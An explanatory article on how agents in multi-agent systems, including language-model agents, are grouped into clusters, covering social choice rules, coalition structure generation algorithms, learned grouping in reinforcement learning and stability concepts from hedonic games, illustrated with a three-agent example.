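# Choosing with whom AI agents coordinate: social choice and cluster formation in multi-agent systems

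## What is being decided when agents are put into clusters?

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program or robot that makes its own decisions. Examples include warehouse robots, satellites, traffic-light controllers and, increasingly, language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model picks each next step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In all but small systems, it is rarely worthwhile for every agent to deal with every other, so the agents work in smaller sets. A cluster is a set of agents that coordinate with one another, which game theorists call a "coalition".

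A software firm might have a pool of six language-model agents. Agent A writes web pages, B maintains the interface through which those pages fetch data, and C looks after the database. D writes tests, E writes documentation and F looks for security holes. Three jobs come in at once: a new search page, an error in the billing records and a security report for a client. The firm could assign A, B and C to the search page, or it could assign only A and B to that job and put C and D on the billing error. A partition divides the whole pool into clusters, with each agent in exactly one cluster. A cluster may have a single member, and six agents allow 203 partitions. Limiting each agent to one cluster is a simplification, since a real testing agent could serve two teams in an afternoon, but most of the theory depends on it.

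Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a roughly similar working arrangement. Agents that run on the company's Claude models share the daily upkeep of a codebase, each agent owns a clear task, and people set the goals and review the output. Asking which colleagues an agent would prefer makes more sense when the agents have different principals than when one firm is the principal of them all. For example, C might belong to an outside company that hosts the database. That company pays for every hour C spends on somebody else's search page, and it may well have instructed C with that expense in mind.

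### Whom to coordinate with, and how

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, survey research on robots, traffic, satellites and language models and propose a single framework for these fields. They start from an older definition of coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. They define it as agents interacting and making decisions for the sake of the whole system's performance, which includes resolving conflicts between their interests. They divide this process into two decisions, whom to coordinate with and how.

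The framework arranges these decisions in a loop with three parts. The first evaluates how well the whole system is doing. The second, which Sun and colleagues call "social choice on who to coordinate with", forms the clusters. In the third, the agents within each cluster coordinate by fixed rules, bargaining, learning or some other method. The loop then returns to evaluation. In the software firm, a first pass might put A and B on the search page. If the evaluation then shows that the page is slow because of the database, the next pass might add C.

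In one of the survey's examples, several robots chase several targets. Each target is a task, and the robots pursuing the same target form a cluster. In another, search and rescue robots often arrange themselves in a line or a V and then sweep the ground. Sun and colleagues classify the sweep under "how" and the formation under "who", presumably because the shape determines which robots are neighbours.

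The two decisions are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because whether A should work with B depends partly on how well they would work together, which nobody knows until they have tried. The loop deals with this by revising the clusters based on results. It still needs a standard for judging those results. Sun and colleagues mention a balance or trade-off between the interests of individual agents, but they don't specify its terms.

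### A centre that decides, and agents that work it out

In a centralised system, as Sun and colleagues describe it, all agents communicate with a control centre, and the centre decides which of them coordinate with which. In a hierarchical or decentralised system, some or all of the agents have to reason out for themselves which others their work depends on, and several clusters emerge from that reasoning. (Sun and colleagues count a centralised system as one big cluster with the centre in the middle, since every message runs through it. In the sense used here, a controlling centre is a program or person with the power to assign agents to clusters, and it may create as many clusters as it likes.)

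Most language-model systems are centralised and follow a predefined workflow, according to *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026). *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes each agent in such a system as idle until the controller gives it a subtask. In June 2025 Anthropic described its Research system in similar terms, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents running in parallel. Central control allows a consistent plan for the whole job, but *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that the controller may become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, and that its failure can stop the whole system.

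One alternative is to have agents bid for tasks. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, each agent estimates how well it could do a task and submits a confidence score. Coding agents bid high on coding tasks and research agents on research tasks, so tasks go to specialists without a central routing program. If an agent fails, the system announces the task again to the other agents. An agent bids only for tasks, and its partners are whichever agents win other parts of the same task.

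Who chooses the clusters is a separate question from who may talk to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a centralised system as one whose only links run between an orchestrator and each agent, and a hybrid system as one that adds some direct links between agents. Both definitions concern communication channels. An engineer can let six agents talk freely without giving any of them a say in who the other five are. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its coding agent in which agents message one another but are still managed centrally. Sun and colleagues favour some mixture of hierarchy and decentralisation.

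Agents that work out their own dependencies can miss indirect ones. Sun and colleagues give an example with three agents, in which A is influenced by B and B is influenced by C. Any issue between A and B then has to involve C, so the three form a cluster even though A and C have no direct connection. In the software firm, A asks B to rename a field in the interface, but B cannot do so until C has changed a table in the database. A centre with a map of all the dependencies can identify this cluster immediately. Agent A, which knows only that it needs B, has to learn about C from B or find out when the page breaks. Following such chains far enough could put the whole pool into one cluster. Sun and colleagues point to models with sparser and more accurately weighted links, which would let a system ignore the weak ones.

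### What the words "social choice" call for

Sun and colleagues call the choice of partners a social choice but specify no rule for combining preferences. Under the heading of "who", they review communication networks that follow from physical layout, hand design or optimisation, and graphs that record conflicts and dependencies. If A's best partner is B and B's best partner is C, somebody must decide who works with whom, and their framework includes no method for doing so. Coalition formation, voting, rules of group membership and matching are four bodies of theory that can provide one, and all of them rely on a few common definitions.

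A preference is a subjective comparison, such as agent A preferring X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) discusses two conditions that theorists usually impose. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if an agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. Completeness is demanding here because each agent in a pool of six could be in any of 32 clusters and would have to rank them all.

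This definition doesn't require an agent to have feelings. The ranking may come from a principal's instructions, records of earlier jobs, or a language model's own answers when asked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that language models often overestimate their own capabilities, and recommends that bids reflect an agent's track record as well as its stated confidence. The same caution seems right for an agent's statements about which partners would help it.

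Utility is a number that represents a preference, with a higher number for an option that the agent ranks higher. If A gets 4 from one cluster and 1 from another, the gap may also represent how much the difference matters to A. It is harder to settle whether A's 4 is more than B's 3. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, use measures that require such comparisons and remark that the assumption is debatable. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between persons is meaningless. A firm that measures every agent's results in minutes saved can perhaps ignore the problem, but it remains when the agents have different principals who want different things.

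A social choice rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of several parties into one collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats such a rule as a mathematical function and illustrates it with a choice between two options. Each voter casts a vote of 1 for the first option or −1 for the second. Majority rule adds the votes and picks the first option if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative, with a tie at zero. Dictatorship returns one fixed individual's vote, regardless of the others. For clusters, the inputs are the agents' preferences and the output is a partition of the agents into clusters.

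Under this definition, a dictatorship is a social choice rule, so calling a procedure a social choice rule does not guarantee that it is fair. The definition also leaves open who carries out the rule, because the function consists only of which output goes with which input. A controlling centre could collect six rankings and compute the partition, or the agents could arrive at the same partition by exchanging messages. A centre may therefore serve the agents' preferences closely, and a decentralised procedure may give one agent all the influence.

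### Similarity, dependence and preference

Engineers often cluster agents by something other than preference, such as similarity. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) sorts agents by their abilities and goals before training them. Letting several agents share one neural network reduces the computation needed for training, but it works badly when the agents have different jobs. The method records what each agent observes and what reward it receives after various actions, then trains a model to predict those results with the help of a short code for each agent. Because the code has to improve the predictions, it captures what is peculiar to that agent. A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes, and each group gets its own network.

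Christianos and colleagues report that, in simulated tasks with up to 200 agents, sharing a network within each group of similar agents could earn higher returns than using one network for all agents or a separate network for each. The performance of a single shared network dropped sharply with only three different targets to learn, even when it received each agent's number as an extra input. They give the example of a team of robots running a restaurant, where the cooks shouldn't each have to learn to chop separately and a waiter has almost nothing to learn from a cook. That is a good reason to train the cooks together, but the waiter needs to work with a cook at dinner time, and grouping agents by similarity would separate them.

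Grouping agents by dependence finds pairs that grouping by similarity misses. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) defines an agent as dependent on another if the other can help it reach a goal or prevent it from doing so. In its example of a research laboratory with five members, an expert in telecommunications has to review a paper on signal processing, and a colleague in signal processing has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do the other's review, so they trade. A third researcher needs someone to typeset his articles. Both of these colleagues could do it, but neither needs anything from him. Sichman's agents do not help automatically, so this researcher can work out from the dependencies whom to ask, but not who will agree. Sichman therefore has each agent estimate whether a possible partner also depends on it, and approach first those who share its goal. *Contextual and Possibilistic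 Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) draws dependencies as a network of arrows and identifies coalitions from its structure, but adds that a coalition is supposed to give each member enough to make joining worthwhile, so the method also relies on something very like a preference.

Clustering by preference starts from each agent's ranking of the clusters it could be in, whatever the reasons for that ranking. An agent may rank a cluster highly because it resembles the members, because it needs them, or because its principal has a contract with theirs. Similarity is normally mutual, but preferences and dependencies often are not, since A may want or need to work with B when B does not want or need to work with A.

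The usual model is the hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own cluster. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies it to language-model agents on the grounds that an agent's performance depends on its collaborators and not on how the other agents are grouped. This assumption is plausible for the search page and the security report, but it would fail if the two clusters competed for the same computing budget.

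### Three agents and five partitions

We can compare the rules using a small example with only A, B and C from the software firm. Each agent *i* assigns a number *v*ᵢ(*j*) to every other agent *j*, and its utility in a cluster *S* is the sum of these numbers over the other members of *S*. Being alone is worth 0. Aziz and colleagues, who use this notation, call a game of this form additively separable.

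The numbers here are invented, but they fit the story. A values B at 4, because its pages are useless without the interface, and C at 1. B values A at −1, since A sends it a stream of requests, and C at 3. C values A at −2 and B at 1. In the cluster of all three, A therefore gets 4 + 1 = 5, B gets −1 + 3 = 2 and C gets −2 + 1 = −1. Three agents allow five partitions:

| Partition | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
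|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 5 | 2 | −1 |

A gets 0 in two of these rows because it is alone in both. In a hedonic game, A is indifferent to whether B and C share a cluster.

Adding up values is convenient but somewhat crude, because it treats a second testing agent as worth as much to a cluster as the first. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* instead rates a cluster on each skill by its best member, averages those ratings, and accounts for coordination overhead. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on coding and 0.2 on research, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Their cluster is rated 0.9 on coding and 0.8 on research, for an average of 0.85 before overhead. Adding a copy of either agent would not raise that average. The simple sum is easier to defend for A, B and C because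 their jobs do not overlap.

In the numbers for the three-agent chain from Sun and colleagues, A draws most from B and B draws most from C, so judged by dependence, all three belong together. C ranks {B, C} first, then being alone, then {A, B, C}, and {A, C} last. B also ranks {B, C} first, then {A, B, C}, then being alone, and {A, B} last. A ranks {A, B, C} first, then {A, B}, then {A, C}, and being alone last. No partition gives all three agents their first choice.

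## How does a controlling centre choose the clusters?

A controlling centre can compute the clusters from values it already has, or it can try groupings and learn from the results. To compute them, it needs a value *v*(*S*) for every cluster *S* it could form. It then looks for the partition whose clusters have the highest total value. Researchers call this task coalition structure generation.

In the example with agents A, B and C, a cluster's value is the sum of what its members get. {A, B} is worth 4 − 1 = 3, {A, C} is worth 1 − 2 = −1, {B, C} is worth 3 + 1 = 4, and {A, B, C} is worth 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. So the centre puts all three agents in one cluster, for a total of 6. The next best partition, {B, C} with A alone, has a total of 4.

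Agent C gets −1 from this decision, when it could have had 1 in a cluster with B. Being grouped with A lowers C's payoff by 2, and that loss would have to exceed 4 before leaving A out gave a higher total. C therefore has a motive to exaggerate its loss or leave the cluster, and the calculation doesn't account for either possibility.

With three agents the centre can check every partition by hand, but the number grows very fast:

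| Agents | Possible clusters | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion partitions a second would need almost 150 years for 25 agents.

### Building up from small clusters

Checking partitions one at a time repeats a lot of work. If D and E do better apart than together, that holds however the centre arranges the other four agents. (This relies on the same assumption as the hedonic game, that outsiders make no difference to a cluster. Many real problems fit it but clearly not all, as Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues remark in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014).)

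Dynamic programming is a general technique that solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. Here it works out, for every set of agents *S*, the most that those agents can produce among themselves, either as one cluster or split into several. Call this amount *f*(*S*). Then

*f*(*S*) = the larger of *v*(*S*) and the best *f*(*S*₁) + *f*(*S*₂),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ run through all the ways of cutting *S* in two. Cuts into three or more parts need no separate check, because *f* already includes the best way of cutting each half further.

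For A, B and C, the program starts with the single agents, which are worth 0 each, and then takes the pairs. A and B are worth 3 together and 0 apart, so *f* is 3. A and C are worth −1 together, so they are better apart and *f* is 0. For B and C, *f* is 4. Finally, the program compares the cluster of all three, which is worth 6, with the three ways of splitting it in two. Splitting off A gives 0 + 4 = 4, splitting off B gives 0 + 0 = 0 and splitting off C gives 0 + 3 = 3. These are all less than 6, so the program keeps the cluster whole.

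There are 3ⁿ possible cuts to check for *n* agents, because each agent can be in the first half, in the second half or outside the set, or about half as many if we ignore which half is which. For 25 agents, 3ⁿ is roughly 850 billion, and the number of partitions is about five million times larger. The method's practical drawbacks are that it keeps three tables of 2ⁿ entries each in memory and has no usable answer until it finishes.

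### Searching by cluster size

Rahwan and colleagues' own algorithm, first presented in 2007, is an "anytime" algorithm, which means it produces an answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. It sorts the partitions into classes by the sizes of their clusters. The 203 partitions of six agents fall into 11 classes. One class contains the 15 partitions into three pairs, and another contains the 60 partitions into a trio, a pair and a single agent. With 24 agents, there are some 4.4 × 10¹⁷ partitions but only 1,575 classes.

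The algorithm begins by reading through the cluster values once and recording the highest and the average value for each size. These figures set upper and lower limits on the value of the best partition in each class, before the algorithm examines any partition in it. A partition into three pairs can be worth at most three times the best pair, and will often be worth less because the best pair can appear only once. The best partition into three pairs must be worth at least three times the average pair, because that is the average value of the partitions in the class. The algorithm discards any class whose upper limit is below the lower limit of another.

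During the same pass, the algorithm finds the best partition with at most two clusters and also values the partition in which every agent is alone. This takes little computation, because choosing one cluster determines the other. If no cluster has a negative value, the best partition found so far is worth at least 1/*n* of the optimum for *n* agents. This is because the optimal partition has at most *n* clusters, so at least one of them provides at least 1/*n* of the total value, and the algorithm has already valued that cluster together with the cluster of all remaining agents. Including the partition of single agents raises the guarantee to 2/*n*. For 25 agents that is only 8%, but the limits on the classes usually let Rahwan and colleagues guarantee at least 40% at this stage.

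The algorithm then searches the class with the highest upper limit and discards every class that can no longer beat the best partition found. Within a class, it builds partitions one cluster at a time. Suppose it has chosen {A, B} as the first of three pairs. If the value of {A, B} plus twice the value of the best pair is no higher than the best total so far, it skips all three partitions that start this way. Programmers call this method branch and bound. The search ends when no classes remain, or earlier if the centre accepts, say, 95% of the optimum.

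Rahwan and colleagues tested the algorithm on random values with up to 27 agents, using an ordinary quad-core PC. With 25 agents, it found a partition guaranteed to be worth more than 90% of the optimum in about 0.3 seconds for the easiest kind of values and about 250 seconds for the hardest. They designed the hardest kind after proving that the two customary kinds favour partitions with few clusters. In their design, the biggest classes also have the highest upper limits, so the algorithm can discard very little. It found the exact optimum between 1.7 and 570 times faster than an improved version of dynamic programming. The 570 figure is for 27 agents, for which they extrapolated the dynamic programming time from runs with up to 25.

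Sorting by size also helps a centre that knows how many clusters it needs. The software firm has three jobs, so it wants three clusters. That leaves 3 of the 11 classes and 90 of the 203 partitions to consider.

### What the newer algorithms add

Later exact algorithms save time mainly by making fewer cuts. With four agents, dynamic programming can cut the full set into two pairs and then cut a pair into single agents, so it can reach every class without cutting a trio.

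*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents SMART, an algorithm for which the set sizes to cut are worked out in advance, once for each number of agents. Two processes share the cutting and run in parallel. With ten agents, one cuts sets of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 10 while the other cuts sizes 2, 8 and 10, and together they cover every class. SMART also runs two other search methods at the same time, so easy cases finish sooner. In the worst case it takes 427 seconds for 25 agents and 3,390 seconds for 27, about half as long as improved dynamic programming (887 and 7,078 seconds).

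A newer algorithm, SEFAR, uses as many processes as it takes to cover the classes quickly, for example three for eight agents. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 to 22 agents in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. With 22 agents, its worst-case time was 7.9 seconds, compared with 24.7 for improved dynamic programming. They did not test it against SMART, which took 12.3 seconds for 22 agents in the 2024 paper. The two papers report identical times for the older algorithms at that size, so comparing SEFAR's time with SMART's is probably fair, although SEFAR may be using more processor cores. An older hybrid algorithm was still faster than SEFAR on one of the nine kinds of random values.

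These gains only slightly raise the number of agents an algorithm can handle, because each extra agent roughly triples the work. An algorithm that is three times as fast can handle one more agent in the same time. If SMART's worst-case time keeps tripling with each added agent, 30 agents will take about a day and 40 agents about 170 years.

For larger systems, the centre has to give up the guarantee. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, which starts from some partition and repeatedly splits one cluster or merges two, moving to the most valuable partition it has generated. In the small example, a search that starts with all three agents alone would first merge B and C, for a total of 4, and then add A, for 6. When SALDAE finds a new best partition, it also tries the partitions between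 that one and the previous best. It runs several searches at once and keeps them from searching the same partitions.

SALDAE can handle thousands of agents. On problems with up to 20 agents, which are small enough to check, it found the optimum in 91% of cases for one kind of random values, compared with 7% and 5% for two rival methods. With hundreds of agents the optimum is unknown, so Taguelmimt and colleagues could only compare SALDAE with its rivals, and it mostly did at least as well.

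All these algorithms take the cluster values as given. For 25 agents that means more than 33 million numbers, which a firm probably couldn't measure. Asking how much each agent gains from each of the others, as in the example, reduces the list to 600, but the search is still hard.

### When a network limits the clusters

In many systems, agents without a connection can't work together, so a centre can rule out some clusters. Suppose that 25 agents stand in a line and each cluster must be an unbroken stretch of it. Choosing a partition then means choosing which of the 24 links to cut, which leaves about 16.8 million partitions instead of 4.6 × 10¹⁸. There are only 325 possible clusters. The centre can find the best division of the first two agents, then of the first three, and so on, each time working out only where the last cluster should begin.

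In *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2014) represent the agents as points in a network and require every cluster to be connected, so that its members are linked either directly or through other members. They also assume that two agents without a direct connection do not affect each other's contribution to a cluster. The time needed to choose the clusters then depends on the network's treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and rises as the network becomes less like one. For treewidth *w*, the number of steps is roughly *w*ʷ times the number of agents. The time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of agents if the treewidth is fixed, but it rises steeply with treewidth, so the method works well for sparse networks and poorly for dense ones.

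The problem is NP-complete even for networks that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines, and even if a cluster's value is the sum of its members' pairwise values. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the case.

The assumption about unconnected agents can make the model misvalue a cluster. In the software firm, A talks to B and B talks to C, so an engineer might connect them in a line with B in the middle. The model would then value the cluster of all three at 3 + 4 = 7. The true value is 6, because A and C also affect each other through the database. The model leaves out A's gain of 1 from C and C's loss of 2 from A, so C looks better off in the big cluster than it is.

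### Learning the groups from experience

Reinforcement learning does not need a list of cluster values. The agents act in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receive a numerical reward. A training program then adjusts them so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Training a whole team as one agent soon becomes impractical, since eight agents with five possible actions each have 390,625 joint actions. One remedy is a coordination graph, which links the agents that need to take account of one another. Even if all 28 pairs are linked, evaluating each pair separately involves only 28 × 25 = 700 combinations.

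Most of this work trains the agents centrally and lets them act separately. During training, one program has access to every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions based on its own observations and any messages the design allows. The centre still influences those choices through what the agents learned in training.

*Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) presents GACG, a system that learns both the links between agents and how to group them. At each moment, GACG estimates from current observations how important it is for each pair of agents to interact. A second component groups agents whose observations over the last few steps are similar. GACG then draws the links at random around the estimated importance values, so that links within one group tend to appear or disappear together. Agents pass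 information along these links before they act. The training also encourages members of a group to behave alike and different groups to behave differently.

Duan and colleagues tested GACG on battles from the computer game StarCraft II. They report that it did better than earlier methods on four of the six maps, while all the methods performed about equally well on the other two. On two maps with eight agents each, two groups worked better than four, and both worked better than having no groups or putting each agent in its own group. Looking back ten steps worked better than looking back one, five or twenty.

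GACG groups agents by similarity of experience, which is reasonable for soldiers on the same part of a battlefield. A cook and a waiter would be placed in different groups, though the separate estimate for each pair could still link them. The designer also fixes the number of groups in advance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (2025) lets the number change during training by splitting groups and merging those that have become similar enough.

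Other methods build groups around leaders. In SOG (2022), selected agents invite others to join them and the others pick a leader, so the agents have some say in the grouping. The leader and its followers then work from a consensus. *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours leaders that can reach the most teammates within a set number of steps. Each follower considers only the leaders within its reach, and each group learns its own joint policy.

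Learned groups can change in the middle of a task. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one episode, chosen as representative, of a battle with 64 agents. The groups came to match the flanks of the battlefield, although the training included no instruction to group by position, and their sizes shifted as agents dropped out. For AI agents with different skills, *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) has a similar goal of regrouping during a task to maximise reward minus communication cost, but leaves it as future work. After several regroupings, it is very hard to tell which one led to a good result.

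### One policy for pairing, another for acting

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Agent Grouping in Cooperative Systems* (Hu, 2025) separates the choice of partners from the decisions that follow it. The motivating case is a health programme for medical interns, in which an app matches teams each week to compete on measures such as step counts and decides each day whether to send each intern an encouraging message. A high-level policy makes the weekly matches and a low-level policy makes the daily decisions.

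Twenty teams can form pairs in about 655 million ways, so the high-level policy can't rate each complete arrangement. Hu's program rates each possible pair and finds the set of pairs with the highest combined rating. This is the additive shortcut from the first half of the section, except that the program learns the ratings.

In a simulation with ten teams of ten people, the learned policy earned an average reward of −143. Matching teams and sending messages at random earned −249, always sending a message earned −238, and never sending one earned −260. The improvement is large, but the learned policy chose both the matches and the messages. Hu does not report a run with random matches and learned messages, so we can't tell how much the matching contributed. There are also only 945 ways to pair ten teams, few enough for a program to check one by one.

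### A person who proposes new groups

In *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the system forms its own groups during training and asks a person for help during use. In training, a network estimates how much each agent contributes to its group. Agents below the group's average move to the next group, where the same test applies. Some agent is below average whenever contributions are unequal, so this rule will nearly always move at least one. Neither the agent nor the receiving group has a say in the move.

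Once the agents are in use, the system monitors how much the estimated values vary within and between groups. If the variation exceeds its recent maximum, the system prompts a person to help. This person, who need not be an expert, sees the agents' positions and health and proposes new groups. A trained evaluator then estimates whether the proposed groups would do better than the current ones, and the person can revise the proposal in response.

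HARP's tests also used StarCraft II:

| Map | GACG | HARP without a person | HARP with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| MMM | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 53.1% | 65.6% | 100% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 48.7% | 93.7% | 100% |
| corridor | 0% | 93.7% | 100% |

The figures are shares of battles won. The perfect record on all six maps doesn't show that people are good at choosing groups, because the person also told the agents what to do, and Hu, Shi and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of help. Comparing the automatic methods is more informative about grouping, though they differ in other ways too. GACG won about half its battles on one of the two hardest maps and none on the other, while HARP won 93.7% on both without human help. So a grouping method that does well on some maps may fail completely on others.

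### Agents that must find out whom they value

The agents in these StarCraft battles share one reward. Choosing clusters is more complicated when each agent has its own reward and discovers how valuable its partners are only by working with them, because the clusters then determine what each agent can learn.

Suppose that A doesn't initially know what B and C are worth to it. A day in a cluster with both gives A a total of 5. If A can see who contributed what, it learns both numbers, 4 and 1, on the first day. If it sees only the total, it needs a second day in a different cluster to separate them. Learning theorists call the detailed feedback "semi-bandit" and the total "bandit". In a pool of *n* agents, an agent that sees only totals has *n* − 1 unknown numbers to work out, so it needs at least *n* − 1 different clusters, and more if results vary from day to day.

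Experimenting can also lower an agent's payoff. C loses 2 on each day it spends with A, and it has to spend at least one such day to find out. If agents can share what they learn, each would rather have the others run these trials. An agent may also have one bad day with a good partner and never go back, so it never corrects its mistaken estimate.

A centre can avoid some of this by ordering agents to take part in trials. To maximise total value, it needs only the joint value of each pair. With 25 agents there are 300 pairs, and 12 pairs can work each day, so trying them all takes 25 days. That is feasible if a pair's value stays the same in a larger cluster and doesn't change during the trials. The centre can also send C to work with A for the day, however much worse off that leaves C.

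### Somebody has to pick the objective

Whether the centre computes the clusters or learns them, it needs values that it knows or can discover, and a single quantity to maximise. Neither method determines what that quantity should be, and choosing a different one can change the clusters. In the example, the centre counts A, B and C equally. If the firm decided that an hour lost by its outside partner matters three times as much as one of its own, it would multiply C's values by three. The cluster of all three would then score 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, while {B, C} with A alone would score 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so the centre would leave A on its own.

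The choice is easier to overlook in the learned systems because it is built into the reward. On HARP's corridor map, six agents face 24 enemies, and one learned group acts as a decoy, drawing most of the enemies away. Since every agent receives the team's reward, the assignment counts as good for the decoys too. If each decoy had a principal who bore its losses, those principals would rank the decoy group near the bottom.

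Rahwan and colleagues recognise that selfish agents care only about their own utility. They argue that the system's designer should still compute the best partition, as a standard for judging the clusters that actually form. To bring that partition about, the designer would also need a mechanism to motivate the agents.

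## When will agents stay in the clusters they are given?

The partition with the highest total welfare puts A, B and C in one cluster, where C gets −1. C could get 0 by working alone, so it will leave unless something stops it. Whether a partition lasts depends on which moves the agents may make and on who can block them.

Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, gave each person a utility that depends on both the goods they consume and the group they belong to. Earlier game theorists had mostly assumed that everyone cooperates and asked how to divide the proceeds, according to Bullinger's *Computing Desirable Outcomes in Coalition Formation* (2022). Later work dropped the goods, leaving a model called the hedonic game, in which utility depends only on the group. The model got little attention for about twenty years. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic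 Coalition Structures*, helped revive it and introduced the additively separable version used in the example with A, B and C.

### Moves by one agent and moves by several

Let π be a partition, π(*i*) the cluster that contains agent *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*S*) the utility that *i* gets from cluster *S*.

A partition π is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing cluster or be alone. Formally, *u*ᵢ(π(*i*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*T* ∪ {*i*}) for every agent *i* and every *T* that is either another cluster in π or the empty set. This definition assumes that *i* can join *T* without the consent of its members.

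Under individual stability, any member of a cluster can veto a newcomer who would make that member worse off. A partition is individually stable if there is no agent *i* and no cluster *T*, possibly empty, such that *i* would gain by joining *T* and *u*ⱼ(*T* ∪ {*i*}) ≥ *u*ⱼ(*T*) for every *j* already in *T*. Because *T* can be empty, nobody can stop an agent from leaving to work alone.

Core stability concerns agents who leave together. A set *S* of agents blocks π if *u*ᵢ(*S*) > *u*ᵢ(π(*i*)) for every *i* in *S*, and a partition is core stable if no set blocks it. The members of *S* may come from several clusters, and the agents they leave behind can't prevent the move.

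Every Nash stable partition is individually stable, because Nash stability rules out all profitable moves, while individual stability rules out only those that the receiving cluster would accept. Nash stability and core stability don't imply each other. In a Nash stable partition, two agents in different clusters may want to leave and pair up, even though neither would want to join the other's whole cluster. The example of A, B and C will show that a core stable partition may not be Nash stable. Under strict core stability, a set of agents can block a partition if at least one member gains and none loses. Strict core stability implies both core stability and individual stability.

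### The right to enter and the right to refuse

None of the five partitions of A, B and C is Nash stable. If all three are alone, A would join B. In {A, B}, {C}, agent B would leave A for C, and in {A, C}, {B}, agent C would leave A for B. In {A, B, C}, C would rather be alone. In {B, C}, {A}, A would join B and C and go from 0 to 5. With free entry, the agents can cycle: A joins B and C, C leaves, B follows C, and A is alone again.

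The loop stops if B and C can refuse to let A join. A's arrival would take B from 3 to 2 and C from 1 to −1, so both would refuse. Since B and C are already in their favourite cluster, neither would join a blocking set, and A can't improve its position alone. So {B, C}, {A} is both individually stable and core stable, and it is the only one of the five partitions that is either.

An agent might also need permission to leave. Bullinger and Romen (2025), in *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*, suggest a contract that ends only if nobody in the old cluster would lose by it. Theorists call a partition contractually Nash stable if no agent can gain by a move that its old cluster would allow, and contractually individually stable if no agent can gain by a move that both clusters would allow. The rules give different answers in the example:

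| Who can veto a move | Name of the stability concept | Stable partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nash | none |
| The cluster the agent joins | individual | {B, C}, {A} |
| The cluster the agent leaves | contractual Nash | {A, B, C} and {A, B}, {C} |
| Both clusters | contractual individual | {A, B, C}; {A, B}, {C}; and {B, C}, {A} |

The centre's choice, {A, B, C}, therefore lasts if C needs permission to leave, because A and B would both be worse off if C left. The same rule can keep B in a cluster with A, where B's welfare is −1. With a veto on entry instead, total welfare is 4 rather than 6, but no agent does worse than it would alone.

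Bullinger proposes a compromise in which a majority of the cluster decides. The majority rule makes no difference here, since B and C agree about A. In a cluster of ten, though, a unanimity rule lets one member keep out an agent that the other nine want.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Even with a veto on entry, there may be no stable partition. Suppose that the agents have these preferences instead:

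| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A, B} | {A, C} | alone | {A, B, C} |
| B | {B, C} | {A, B} | alone | {A, B, C} |
| C | {A, C} | {B, C} | alone | {A, B, C} |

If A and B are together, B and C block the partition, since B prefers C to A and C prefers B to being alone. For the same reason, C and A block it if B and C are together, and A and B block it if A and C are together. Any agent would leave a cluster of all three, and any two would pair up if all were alone. So no partition is core stable. None is individually stable either, because when two agents are together, the third would welcome the one that wants to join it.

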